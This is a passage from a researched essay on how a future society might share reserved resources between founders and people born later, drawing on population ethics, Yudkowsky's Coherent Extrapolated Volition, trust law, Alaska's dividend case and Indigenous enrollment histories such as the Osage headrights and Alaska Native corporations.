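The table shows each share as a percentage of its starting value, and the last two columns assume a new generation every 30 years. The differences are modest after a century, but after a thousand years members of an open class could have a quarter of the original share or practically nothing, depending on how many children people have.

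If a fund's income and membership both grew by 1% a year, each member's payment would stay the same. An investment fund might grow that fast for a long time, but the number of stars within reach does not grow.

### Leake and Cannell on founding shares

The AI writers Tamsin Leake and Jacob Cannell debated founding shares of future computing power online. Leake wanted everyone now alive to start with a roughly equal share of all the computing power humanity could ever build. Each person would choose how to use it. One might use the whole share to stay alive as long as possible, while another might use part of it to create new people and accept running out sooner. Leake thought present people had a special position because they control who comes into existence next.

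Cannell replied that this would be like the American colonists dividing up all future wealth in 1700. Families that had few children, or left everything to the eldest son, would keep their wealth concentrated, while others would divide theirs among many heirs. Cannell thought this would lead to extreme inequality, and that something close to it had happened in the colonial South.

The effect can be large even when inheritance doesn't favour eldest sons. Suppose parents leave their shares equally to their children when they die, and everyone marries into a family of the same size as their own. An only child inherits two shares, one from each parent. After five generations of only children, each descendant holds 32 founding shares. After five generations of families with four children, each descendant holds 1/32 of a share, about a thousandth as much, though none of these people chose the size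 of their ancestors' families.

Cannell also asked what was so special about people today that society should reset the distribution of wealth for them, especially when it would become unequal again. He thought an AI that served humanity would probably have to reward those who helped to create it, so even the founding shares might not be equal. He doubted that most people alive now would have any real control over who came next, because the few who built the most powerful AI would have nearly all of that control.

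Cannell predicted that most people would not want a society in which the first owners could live forever on rent. He thought they would prefer to tax permanent wealth and pass some of it to new people, who would also be citizens. He offered no survey to support this, and present inheritance taxes are a doubtful guide because they fall due at death and these owners might not die.

Leake's proposal is better at making people consider the resources a new life will need, and it lets people who want no children keep what they have. But it treats the newcomer as something a founder can buy, even though the newcomer has needs of their own and had no part in the founder's decision. Cannell's tax would meet those needs, but it would partly open a closed class.

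### Can someone born later complain?

Suppose the class is closed at its founding date, and Mina is born 60 years later to parents who are members. Her parents have shares, but she was born too late to get one. Whether this wrongs her depends partly on whether people who do not exist yet have any claims.

Person-affecting views hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate them with the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, we have duties only to people who already exist, so founders could keep the whole reserve. But this version also implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it for reasons like that. A milder version gives existing people extra weight but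 still counts everyone else.

Even the strict version would help the founders only until Mina is born. Shulman and Bostrom point out that person-affecting ethics no longer complicates the question once highly efficient digital minds exist, because those minds are then among the people an act can affect. The same is true of a child once she is born, so a founder who appealed to this view on the founding day would have to count Mina 60 years later.

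On impartial views, it does not matter when someone is born. If the aim is the greatest total well-being, whether to admit newcomers depends on how much people benefit from extra resources. If the class doubles and each share halves, the total rises only if each person has more than half the well-being that members had before. This is likely if members spent most of their original shares on luxuries, but unlikely if the smaller share barely covers food. If well-being consists of years of life, and each star supports the same number of years, the total stays the same. One person living for a million years might then count the same as ten people living for 100,000 years each.

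Shulman and Bostrom describe views that fall in between, on which people have strong reasons not to create lives that aren't worth living but no duty to create good ones. A society that held such a view could close the class only if it made sure that children born outside the class had enough for a decent life.

The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, complicates Mina's complaint. Which child a couple has depends on which egg and sperm meet, so a small change in timing produces a different person. A rule about shares would affect when people married and conceived. Under an open rule, Mina's parents might have had a different child a month earlier or never met. If her life is worth living, it is hard to see how the closed rule made her worse off, because without it she would not exist.

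This reply resembles telling Omar's copy to be grateful for having been made, and it would also excuse enslaving everyone born after the founding day. Even if Mina exists only because of what the founders decided before her birth, her existence doesn't depend on whether the society pays her next year. She can accept that the original decision did not harm her and still object to the society continuing to enforce it.

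The founders existed before either rule, so they can complain of dilution without the difficulty that the choice of rule affects whether they exist. But a birth takes something from them only if the whole reserve was already theirs, and they would have to show that it was. They did not make the stars, and they did nothing to earn being born before the founding date.

Shulman and Bostrom's argument for favouring existing people rests on uncertainty about population ethics. They think it is most defensible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if it would probably be better to spend everything on more efficient minds. This supports protecting the founders from losing everything, but it doesn't show that they should withhold surplus resources from their grandchildren.

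### Whose wishes should an AI start from?

A similar question arose in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. It would need a starting group, often called the extrapolation base, whose minds it examines.

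Yudkowsky would start with "humanity's billions as they exist today" and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to others, such as chimpanzees. He thought at least some of the key decisions rightly belonged to the living because they "carry the seed complexity", meaning that the values of any later civilization would have to grow out of minds that exist now. He accepted that trillions or more future lives might still seem to matter far more than the six billion people then alive.

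A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives fuller reasons for leaving out animals, aliens and the dead. Living people would decide to include them after enough reflection if that is a good idea, whereas including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that people might agree on without endless bargaining, and it covers those who could object to being left out. The proposal still includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who cannot object, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes.

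A commenter on the page disputes that the boundary is obvious. The commenter imagines a rich woman who wants to weight people by their present influence, an old-fashioned man who wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children who wants to count future generations. The commenter thought none of these was so natural that nobody could argue for another.

These arguments are about who makes the decision, not who receives money. The founders could vote to admit every child born later, just as Yudkowsky's starting group could vote to admit chimpanzees. His proposal therefore supports letting living people write the membership rule, which is unavoidable anyway, but gives little support to paying only them. If young children count because they will live in the future, children not yet born seem to count for the same reason.

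The point about permanent mistakes is more useful, because admitting people to a closed class later is easier than expelling people who depend on their shares. That would favour starting with a closed class, provided the founders have not spent everything by the time they reconsider. But in deciding whether to admit others, the founders would be voting on their own incomes. An ordinary vote would also record what they wanted at the time, while Yudkowsky relied on what people would want if they were wiser and kinder.

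A founding date can also preserve a mistake about who counts. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would have been appalled that the country no longer let white people in each state decide whether black people were persons. An 1800 list of shareholders would probably have left out enslaved people, and if the class were closed and shares passed only by inheritance, their descendants would still have no share.

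### How trust law closes a class

Courts have long dealt with gifts to groups that may still be growing. Suppose a woman leaves $1 million to "my grandchildren" and has four when she dies, but her children may have more. Unless the will provides otherwise, English and American courts usually close the class as soon as any member can demand a share. The four grandchildren receive $250,000 each, and a fifth, born two years later, gets nothing.

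This is hard on the fifth grandchild, but otherwise the trustees would have to wait until no more grandchildren were possible, by which time the first four might be old, or pay now and ask each of them for $50,000 back after the next birth. If the will makes each grandchild wait until age 25, the class stays open until the eldest turns 25, because nobody can demand payment before then.

Courts also count a child who is in the womb on the closing day and later born alive. A reserve could adopt the same rule to avoid excluding children born just after that day. It would need to exclude frozen embryos, though, since a clinic could store them for centuries and then add members to a supposedly closed class.

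When a trust pays out income, the class doesn't have to close permanently. The trustees can divide each payment among the members alive when it falls due, and a child born afterwards shares in the next one without anyone having to return money. A reserved human share could likewise stay open without much administrative trouble if it were a fund that paid a yearly income. But a society that hands out land or galaxies needs a closing date for each distribution, because it cannot easily take back part of what it has given whenever a child is born.

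Trust law also limits how long a class can stay open. The traditional rule against perpetuities required members' interests to become certain within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. A trust for all of a family's descendants forever would break this rule, although many American states have since relaxed or abolished it. The rule was meant to stop the dead from controlling property indefinitely. If a founder lived for a thousand years after the trust began, the class could stay open for 1,021 years, so the rule would barely restrict it.

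### Alaska's larger dividends for longer residence

Alaska once tried a compromise that let newcomers in but paid them less. After oil was discovered at Prudhoe Bay, the state set up a Permanent Fund to save part of its mineral income. In 1980, the legislature voted to pay adult residents a dividend of $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. A resident since statehood would get $1,050, and someone in their first year would get $50. A couple who had lived there since 1978 sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

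The scheme also treated people born in Alaska differently depending on their birth year. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a person born in the state in 1962 would have received $100 less than one born there in 1960. This makes the case a closer comparison for a founding date than a dispute only about people who had moved to the state would be.

Alaska's reasons for the scheme were that it would encourage people to stay, encourage careful management of the fund, and reward residents for past contributions. On fund management, the state argued that residents who expected to share the fund equally with a much larger population in 20 years would press for the highest possible returns straight away, which would mean riskier investments.

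The court struck down the scheme by eight votes to one. It reasoned that even if larger dividends for future years of residence would encourage people to stay or to manage the fund carefully, dividends for the previous 21 years could not. It also held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose for the state. If Alaska could base dividends on length of residence, the court warned, states could do the same with university tuition, taxes or access to civil service jobs, and so divide their citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes".

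The argument from past contributions was also factually weak. The opinion quotes a state legislator who pointed out that Alaska could not have built the oil pipeline without newcomers' skill and money. Founders of a human reserve would face a similar objection if people born later did most of the work of settling space.

The majority did not decide whether Alaska could have rewarded only future years of residence. Justice Brennan, writing for four justices, doubted that it could. He wrote that an 18-year-old native resident is as much a citizen as a 55-year-old one. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but saw nothing inherently wrong with rewarding past contributions. She objected that the scheme put people who moved from other states at a disadvantage. Brennan's reasoning would protect Mina, but O'Connor's would not, because a child born to members has not moved from anywhere.

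The Alaska case binds American governments, but not a treaty organization or a private trust. It also concerned people whom Alaska already accepted as residents, whereas a closed class denies that people born later are members. The case is therefore a better argument against unequal shares within an open class than against closing the class. Still, a government that refused any payment to citizens born after a certain date would be making a sharper distinction than the one that lost Alaska the case.

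Long lives would make a seniority scheme less unequal among early residents. In 1979, the longest-standing resident would have received 21 times as much as a first-year resident. A century later, if both were still alive, they would have 121 and 101 years of residence, so the first would receive about 20% more. A new arrival that year would still receive only 1/121 of the longest-standing resident's payment.

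### Releasing the reserve in stages

A society that distributes all its resources at once closes the class in practice, even if its rules admit descendants. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project announcement says the scenario's epilogue gives each person, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Once ten billion people had received their shares, nothing would be left for anyone born later.

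The scenario's supplement on space governance suggests getting around this by distributing 10% of space resources now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. A critic of the epilogue proposed a different schedule, in which society would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years to some future competition or civic process. This would hold back far more than the supplement's plan. If stars were evenly spread, the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light-years away would contain seven times as much as the first region, and the shell between 9,000 and 10,000 would contain 271 times as much. Stars in this galaxy lie mostly in a flat disc, so the increase would be slower at first.

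Staging helps people born later, but how much depends on how fast the class grows. Suppose the class grows by 1% a year, nobody dies, and each release is divided equally among everyone then alive. A full portion is what each founder would get if the entire pool were divided equally among the founders. Each founder gets 10% of a full portion at the start and another 3.7% after a century. Someone born just before the second release gets only the 3.7%, about a quarter of the founder's total. Someone born just before the third release, in year 999, gets about 1/29,000 of what a founder has received by then. Such long gaps do little for people born later if the class keeps growing exponentially.

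The society could instead fix the size of each parcel and let births determine how long the pool lasts. The founders would divide a tenth of the pool, and each newborn would receive a parcel as large as a founder's until the rest ran out. If the population grew 1% a year, the pool would last about 231 years, and at 2%, about 116. With two children per couple, it would last for nine more generations, or 270 years. With 1.5 children per couple, the class would never need more than 40% of the pool. This approach treats everyone equally while the pool lasts, and it would give the society a couple of centuries to see how many children long-lived people have before deciding whether to limit the class.

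People would still need an income for living costs under either schedule, because a baby born in year 40 needs food before year 100. Staged distribution suits land, energy and stars, while yearly income can go to whoever is alive that year.

The part held back also needs an owner from the start. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company might use a temporary technological advantage to grab unowned resources in the solar system. Forethought also expects that setting aside resources beyond the solar system for impartial moral purposes would be difficult without some authority able to tax and enforce. If nobody owned the resources held for later release, the first people to reach them might keep them. A trustee could hold them for members not yet born, with guards on the probes to protect the claim.

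The trustee would also need protection from the existing members, since they could gain by voting to release everything early. The 1976 constitutional amendment that created Alaska's fund addressed part of this problem by letting the legislature spend the earnings but not the principal.

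## What do Indigenous enrollment rules and per capita payments show?

Several hundred Indigenous nations in the United States and Canada keep rolls of their members, and some pay members equal sums from a common fund. Their experience is the closest thing to a record of how membership rules work when money depends on them. It includes rolls that closed on a fixed date and funds in which each new member reduces the others' shares.

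Indigenous nations are only a partial comparison for a reserved human share. An Indigenous nation is a self-governing political community with its own laws, history and treaties, and its citizens would still belong to it if all payments stopped, whereas a reserved human share would be a fund with a list of recipients. The people a nation leaves out are also human, and often relatives of its citizens, so enrollment disputes are little help in deciding how a society should treat uploads or copies.

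The U.S. and Canadian governments also imposed many of the rules, usually while taking land or trying to absorb Indigenous people into the wider population. When such a rule worked badly, its failure is evidence about the rule and the officials who wrote it, not about how well Indigenous nations govern themselves.

### The Osage roll of 1906

The Osage bought their reservation in what is now Oklahoma from the Cherokees in the 1870s and adopted a written constitution in 1881. Osage anthropologist Jean Dennison (2025) recounts in a teaching case, *The Will of the People*, that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs abolished the Osage government in 1900 and appointed its own leaders, hoping to divide the reservation among individuals.

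The law that carried out the division (U.S. Congress, 1906) closed the roll to children born from July 1907 onward. Everyone on the roll received land, but the oil, gas and other minerals beneath it stayed in common ownership. Each person got an equal right to the income from those minerals, which became known as a headright. There were 2,229 headrights, and later births could not create more.

Osage leaders objected that 244 of the names were on the roll by fraud, and that some of these people had paid to be added. The law gave the principal chief three months to submit a list of such names, required the tribe to prove each case, and made the Secretary of the Interior's decision final. The government kept the full roll. If the leaders were right, each rightful member's income would have been about 12% higher without the extra names.

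The closing date left members of the same family with different rights. An eldest child might have land, a headright and a vote in tribal elections, while the younger children had none of these until a relative died and left them part of a headright. Dennison describes a man who, when younger, never wanted a vote because he could get one only if a parent died.

Inheritance then divided the headrights into fractions. A parent with two children often left each of them half the income and half a vote. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Non-Osage Headright Holders* (2022) records holdings to five decimal places, including 0.64359 of a headright for Animal Aid of Tulsa and 0.30769 for the Archbishop of New York.

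Those owners could acquire headrights because, until 1978, the government let people who were not Osage inherit them. According to a history on the Osage Culture site from the council that oversees the minerals, Congress required courts in 1921 to appoint guardians for Osages of half or more Osage ancestry until they demonstrated "competency". The courts chose local white lawyers and businessmen. Between 1920 and 1925, non-Osages murdered Osages to get their headrights, which oil had made valuable. The guardianship law contributed by putting outsiders in charge of Osage money, and the inheritance rule meant that a killing could transfer a fortune to the killer's family.

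Since 1978, a non-Osage who inherits a headright from an Osage has been able to receive its income only for life. The change did not undo earlier transfers. According to the Osage Nation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, non-Osages still own about 25% of headrights, which would be roughly 560. They can leave these to anyone.

Giving a headright back is much harder. In 2023 the Oklahoma Historical Society wanted to return its interest, which had paid more than $1 million since 1984, adjusted for inflation (Public Radio Tulsa, 2023). But a 1984 law requires a non-Osage owner to offer a headright for sale, first to certain Osage heirs of its original holder, then to other Osages and then to the tribal council. The law does not provide for gifts. Principal Chief Geoffrey Standing Bear, whom Herrera quotes calling it "a one-way street", was campaigning to change the law in 2024.

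A human reserve with inheritable shares could lose them in the same way. If members could leave their shares to anyone, some would leave them to companies, AI systems, or their own uploads. Humans could lose ownership of the reserve even if nobody changed the membership rule. A limit on who may inherit would prevent this, but the Osage case suggests that the limit has to be in place from the start.

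By the early 2000s, nearly 16,000 of about 20,000 people with Osage ancestry could not vote in Osage elections. In 2004 Congress recognized the nation's right to choose its own members and form of government. The constitution that Osage voters then adopted opens membership to all lineal descendants of Osages on the 1906 roll (Native Nations Institute, *Osage Nation*). The Osage Nation (2025) reports that enrollment rose from 9,748 at the end of 2007 to 26,640 in June 2025. Much of this growth must have come from people already alive, because there were about 20,000 descendants before the reform.

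The reform did not change the headrights, which are federally protected property that no part of the Osage government can redistribute. Only headright holders elect the Osage Minerals Council. If the nation had divided the mineral income equally among all 26,640 members, each would have received about a twelfth of what one headright pays.

The Osage separated membership from the right to payments, so they could admit thousands of people without taking anything from those who held headrights. A closed human class could make the same compromise. Mina, born 60 years after the founding, could vote on how the trustees ran the reserve even if she had no share of it. But a vote would not pay for her food, and the Osage arrangement leaves in place an inequality that began with a 1907 cutoff for births.

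### Alaska's corporations and the children born after 1971

In the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971, Congress extinguished Native land claims in return for about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. It put the land and money into corporations owned by Alaska Natives instead of creating reservations. People with at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry who were alive on 18 December 1971 could enroll and receive 100 shares in one of the regional corporations. Most also joined a smaller village corporation.

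The original ban on shareholders selling their stock was due to end after 20 years, but as that date approached, Native leaders persuaded Congress to keep it. *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* notes that shareholders can still vote to create stock that people may sell, but no corporation has done so. The Alaska corporations have therefore avoided much of the loss to outsiders that the Osage suffered.

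Alaska Native corporations had the same trouble with later births. Alaska Public Media (2021) describes a man named Gatten who owned just 10 shares in Utqiagvik's village corporation, all inherited from his mother. The corporation offered homesite lots to original shareholders, but he was too young to qualify. He had inherited two lots from his grandparents, neither with road access. When he tried to exchange one for a more accessible lot, the only ones on offer were beside a sewage lagoon.

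In a law signed in 1988, Congress gave the corporations a way to admit people like him. The law allows a regional corporation to issue additional stock, free of charge if it chooses, to Natives born after the cut-off, people who missed the original enrollment, and Natives who have reached 65. A 1992 amendment extended this to descendants of those born after the cut-off. A Reagan White House document includes the objection that free stock would dilute the value of existing shares. That is true, but a corporation can issue the stock only if existing shareholders vote for it.

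Alaska Native corporations have become more willing to enroll descendants. In 2021, only about a dozen of the roughly 200 regional and village corporations had opened their rolls to them. Sealaska's *An Update for Ineligible Descendants* (September 2022) said that half of the regional corporations had not authorized any stock for descendants. Alaska Business' *A Tradition* later found that nine of the twelve regional corporations had included descendants.

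| Corporation | Decision | Terms for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Sealaska (southeast Alaska) | Began issuing descendant stock in 2007 | 100 shares for life, with at least one-quarter Native ancestry |
| Sealaska | Shareholders dropped the ancestry minimum in June 2022 | Descent from an original shareholder is enough |
| Choggiung (a village corporation with 2,700 shareholders) | Shareholders approved descendant stock in 2022 | A separate class of stock that ends at death |
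| Bering Straits (northwest Alaska) | The corporation put open enrollment to shareholders in 2025 | New classes of stock for descendants and people who missed enrollment |

Some people voted for smaller dividends so that their children and grandchildren could belong. BBNC (2024), the regional corporation for Bristol Bay, says attitudes changed because the original shareholders are getting old, which causes practical problems for some corporations, and because many people want enrollment to connect younger generations with their culture. These reasons would not necessarily apply to a reserve whose members lived for centuries and had nothing in common except being human.

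Descendant stock can also reduce inequality between children from small and large families. If one parent is an original shareholder with 100 shares, an only child in a closed corporation inherits all 100, while a child with three siblings inherits 25. If each child also receives 100 shares at 18, the only child ends up with 200 and the other with 125, which reduces the ratio from 4:1 to 1.6:1. The new shares end when their holder dies, so they do not accumulate over generations as inherited shares can, but they dilute everyone else's shares while they last.

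Opening the roll also left out people born before 18 December 1971 who have less than one-quarter Native ancestry, because Sealaska cannot issue them stock unless Congress changes the law. If two sisters are both one-eighth Native and their mother is an original shareholder, the one born in 1973 can receive 100 shares, while the one born in 1970 must rely on gifts and inheritance. A reform that applied only to people born after the founding of a human reserve could similarly miss anyone the founders had wrongly left out.

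### Blood quantum and lineal descent

Alaska's one-quarter minimum is a blood quantum rule, meaning that eligibility depends on the fraction of a person's ancestry that comes from the group. Officials usually calculate this fraction by averaging those of the two parents. Under lineal descent, a person qualifies by having at least one ancestor on a base roll, regardless of the fraction.

Suppose a nation requires one-quarter ancestry for enrollment. All of Anna's ancestors are from the nation. She, her children and her grandchildren all marry outside it, and each couple has two children.

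| Generation | People | Ancestry | Members with a one-quarter minimum | Members by lineal descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | All | 1 | 1 |
| Her children | 2 | One-half | 2 | 2 |
| Her grandchildren | 4 | One-quarter | 4 | 4 |
| Her great-grandchildren | 8 | One-eighth | 0 | 8 |

After three generations of marriage outside the nation, the one-quarter rule admits none of Anna's eight great-grandchildren, while lineal descent admits all of them. If this pattern continued, the one-quarter rule would eventually leave the nation with no members, while membership under lineal descent would keep growing. Per capita payments from a fixed fund would therefore become very large for the few old people still enrolled under the one-quarter rule and very small for the many members under lineal descent.

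A child's fraction of ancestry from a given nation can shrink even when both parents are Indigenous. Someone whose four grandparents came from four different Indigenous nations has only Indigenous ancestry, but just one-quarter from each nation. If they have a child with someone from a fifth nation, the child will have one-eighth from each of the first four.

The Osage argued about requiring a minimum blood quantum in the community meetings that led to their new constitution. One speaker whom Dennison quotes called blood quantum "a BIA genocide policy", referring to the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Another mocked the records, recalling that officials had listed two brothers with the same parents as three-eighths and one-eighth Osage. Supporters replied that ancestry made a person Osage and that a minimum would encourage people to marry within the tribe. When someone pointed out that a minimum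 would shorten the tribe's existence, one supporter answered, "I would rather it really be Osage just a week". Others thought both sides were focusing on the wrong thing, and wanted members to learn the language or take part in ceremonies.

A society with a human reserve is unlikely to measure fractions of human ancestry, but it would have to decide whether a child needs one member parent or two. Requiring two could have much the same effect as blood quantum. It would exclude a child with one member parent and one parent who had uploaded and lost membership, even though the child would be an ordinary human who needed as much food as any other. As uploading became common, fewer people would have two member parents, and a class meant to protect biological humans could disappear while many of them were still alive.

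### Canada's second-generation cut-off

Canada has a rule like this. The federal government registers people as "Indians" under the Indian Act. Registration, usually called status, gives access to benefits such as drug coverage and education funding. Status differs from citizenship in a First Nation, although the two often overlap.

Since 1985, the Act has had two kinds of registration, under sections 6(1) and 6(2). First Peoples Law's *Bill S-2* (2026) explains that a person registered under section 6(1) passes status on to all their children, while a person registered under section 6(2) passes it on only if the other parent also has status. If Anna had 6(1) status and had children with a man without status, those children would be registered under 6(2). If they also had children with people without status, Anna's grandchildren would have no status. That cutoff comes one generation sooner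 than it would under a one-quarter minimum.

Many Indigenous critics see the rule as a way of making First Nations people disappear on paper. One senator told the Senate of Canada that the federal government had imposed it knowing that communities could not survive if their members married only each other. Another quoted Cora McGuire-Cyrette's testimony that it would lead to the "extinction of status Indians and entire communities".

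Bill S-2, introduced in Parliament in 2025, originally aimed to restore status to about 3,500 people whose families had lost it through enfranchisement. Under this old policy, people gave up status to vote or own property. A court had set a deadline of 30 April 2026 for fixing these losses of status. According to the Anishinabek Nation (2026), which represents First Nations in Ontario, more than 60 witnesses told a Senate committee that the bill did not go far enough. The committee amended it so that a child with one status parent would always inherit status.

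paNOW's *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act* (2026) reported in February that all four opposition parties in the House of Commons supported the change. The Liberal government did not want to make it yet. Indigenous Services Minister Mandy Gull-Masty, a First Nations woman, agreed that the cut-off caused harm but wanted to consult First Nations further first, and argued that the 3,500 people could not wait. RefDesk's *Bill S-2 Stalled as House Rises for Summer* reported that the bill was still stuck in June, after the court's deadline passed.

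Who pays for benefits may help explain who wants a stricter membership rule. Canada's federal government funds many of the benefits that come with status, so another registration costs the government more than it costs people who are already registered. The Assembly of First Nations, the main national organization of chiefs, supports a one-parent rule. But new registrations can also affect existing members, since some communities allocate scarce housing by status. Canada's experience is a reason to ask who would save money under a membership rule before accepting a cultural or administrative justification for it.

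### How casino payments work

In the United States, the best-known per capita payments come from casinos. The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988 limits what a tribal government may do with its net gaming revenue. The government can spend the money on its programs, the general welfare of the tribe and its members, economic development, charity or local government services. It may also pay members directly, but only under a revenue allocation plan that the Interior Department has approved.

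Before the Bureau of Indian Affairs allows individual payments, a tribe's plan must provide enough money for tribal government and economic development. The plan must also protect the interests of children and of adults who cannot legally manage their own affairs, and the tribe must tell recipients that the payments are subject to federal income tax. A tribe that pays without an approved plan breaks the law. *Evaluation of the Bureau of Indian Affairs' Process to Approve Tribal Gaming* (2003), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, found weaknesses and inconsistencies in how the Bureau approved the plans.

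Most tribes do not make these payments, and the Act does not require them to. About 73 had developed plans for them by 2003. By 2016, 130 of the more than 560 federally recognized tribes were making payments, according to *The Reluctant Watchdog* (Galanda, 2016). Some members receive a few hundred dollars a month, and others have received more than $10,000.

A child's payment usually goes into a trust until adulthood. Parents can receive money from it earlier if the child needs it for health, education or welfare. At $1,000 a month, a child enrolled at birth would have $216,000 at 18, before any investment returns or withdrawals. Under the Osage law of 1906, parents instead received the interest on a child's money every quarter until the child turned 21, although officials could stop the payments if they decided someone was squandering them.

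A human reserve that gave newborns their own shares would have to choose between these arrangements. Locking the money away protects the child from greedy parents and gives adults less financial reason to have children. But it also gives poor parents less help while the child is young, when they may need it most. The American rule of releasing money for specific needs seems a reasonable compromise, as long as someone other than the parents checks the withdrawals.

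Gabriel Galanda, a Seattle lawyer of Nomlaki and Concow descent who represents people facing removal from their tribes, thinks per capita payments themselves are a mistake. His *Tribal Per Capita Poverty* (Galanda, 2016) argues that they deepen poverty and that dividing communal wealth among individuals grew out of federal attempts to dissolve tribes. This objection is more serious for a nation than it would be for a human reserve, because private payments can take money away from a nation's communal life, whereas a reserve might exist only to make payments.

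### Does the money cause nations to remove members?

Disenrollment means removing people from the roll, often on the ground that they or an ancestor never qualified. Wikipedia's *Tribal disenrollment* gives a 2020 estimate that 85 of the 574 federally recognized tribes had removed nearly 10,000 people over 15 years. Much of this has happened in California, where advocates and academics estimated that at least two dozen tribes had removed at least 2,500 people in a decade (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2011).

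People removed from a tribe can lose income, benefits and their recognized identity. John Gomez Jr., whom the Pechanga Band of California removed in 2004, told reporters that he lost free health care and $15,000 a month. ICT, an Indigenous news service, describes Ruby Cordero, an 87-year-old basket weaver and one of the last native speakers of Chukchansi, whose tribe decided that she was no longer Chukchansi.

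Money may motivate disenrollment, because expelling some members leaves more for the rest. If a fund pays 1,000 people and they expel 100, each of the remaining 900 gets 11% more. Galanda and Dreveskracht (2015) examined removals over the previous hundred years and found a close correlation between per capita distributions and mass disenrollment. David Wilkins, a Lumbee political scientist, thinks disenrollment is largely modern. His *Putting the Noose on Tribal Citizenship* (2008) found few examples of it in earlier Indigenous history.

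The attempt to remove members of the Chukchansi tribe of the Picayune Rancheria in California is one of the most suspicious cases. The Fresno Bee's *California tribe tries to remove members as casino checks grow* reports that members facing removal stopped receiving their monthly checks just as other members' payments rose from about $200 to around $3,000. The tribe's former attorney had told its leaders that these people were rightfully enrolled and that stopping their payments probably broke the law. But the members who spoke to the newspaper attributed the increase to the tribe having paid off its casino debt. To raise payments fifteenfold through removals alone, the tribe would have had to expel more than nine-tenths of its members.

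Tulalip News' *Tribal Membership Revocations* lists three tribes, including the Chukchansi, that apparently began removing members after their casino income fell. If people attribute removals to greed when payments rise and to hardship when they fall, the timing alone is weak evidence of the motive.

Tribal governments deny acting out of greed. They say they are enforcing their constitutions, and that some people with little connection to the tribe joined for the benefits. The Pechanga council, for instance, said membership claims flooded in after its casino opened in 1995. Casino money could attract people who do not qualify, and so cause removals even if the leaders were honest.

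Disenrollment has other motives too. Gomez thought money was one factor but said he had also questioned the tribe's leaders before an election. In Washington State, the Nooksack Tribe tried to remove 306 people with mixed Nooksack and Filipino ancestry. Tulalip News' *Nooksack tribe re-starts disenrollment process for 306 members* reports that the families believed this ancestry was the reason.

The national figures also suggest that payments alone are not enough to cause removals. Even if all 85 tribes in the 2020 estimate of removals made payments, about 45 of the 130 paying tribes that Galanda counted would have removed nobody. Case studies of removals cannot show how common it is for tribes to make payments without removing anyone, because they leave those tribes out. A better test would compare removal rates in similar tribes with and without payments.

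The cases do support the narrower conclusion that people will fight over old records when a valuable share depends on them. A human reserve would probably see similar disputes over forged birth certificates, secret uploads and undeclared copies. One protection would be a time limit for challenging someone's enrollment. The 1906 Osage law similarly barred the tribe from challenging names that officials had put on the roll before 31 December 1881. Without such a limit, a member who had drawn a share for 200 years could lose it over an old clerical error.

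### Who decides?

People whom a tribe removes usually have little recourse in federal court, largely because of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico and had married a Navajo man. Under a 1939 ordinance, the Pueblo admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Her children grew up at the Pueblo but could not vote in its elections or inherit her home, and they had no right to stay after she died.

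Martinez argued that this violated the equal protection guarantee in the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968. The court ruled against her without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. It held that Congress had not authorized this kind of suit against a tribe in federal court, and that a tribe's power to define its own membership is central to its existence as an independent political community. Complaints like hers normally have to go to tribal courts or officials.

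Keeping federal courts out of tribal membership disputes is defensible, even though Martinez lost. Federal officials had spent a century deciding who counted as Indian, often to reduce the number, and federal judges might impose outside ideas about family and belonging. But keeping them out can leave people who lose their membership without an independent judge, especially if the council that removes them also controls the tribal court.

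A human reserve could not rely on the same defence. The Pueblo existed long before the United States and needs control of its membership to go on governing itself. The reserve would be a creation of some wider society, and an outside court could correct its roll without threatening anyone's self-government. Its members would also have a direct financial interest in each decision. That is a reason to give appeals to judges who receive nothing from the reserve, although such judges might be hard to find among humans if every human were a member.

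### The Freedmen and a promise to descendants

Some citizens of the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Creek and Seminole nations held Black people in slavery. In 1866, after the Civil War, the United States made new treaties with all five nations that ended slavery and addressed the status of the freed people, who became known as Freedmen. Their descendants have argued over citizenship ever since.

The Creek treaty promised the Freedmen and their descendants "all the rights and privileges of native citizens", including an equal interest in the land and national funds. The nation kept this promise at first, and three Black Creek towns had representatives in its legislature. But when federal officials prepared to divide the land around 1900, they made separate rolls for Creeks "by blood" and for Freedmen. They often put people with both African and Creek ancestry on the Freedmen roll, so being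 absent from the "by blood" roll did not prove that someone had no Creek ancestors.

In 1979 the nation, now called the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, adopted a constitution that limited citizenship to people on the "by blood" roll and their descendants. Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy, who both descend from people on the Freedmen roll, applied for citizenship in 2019, and the nation's citizenship board turned them down.

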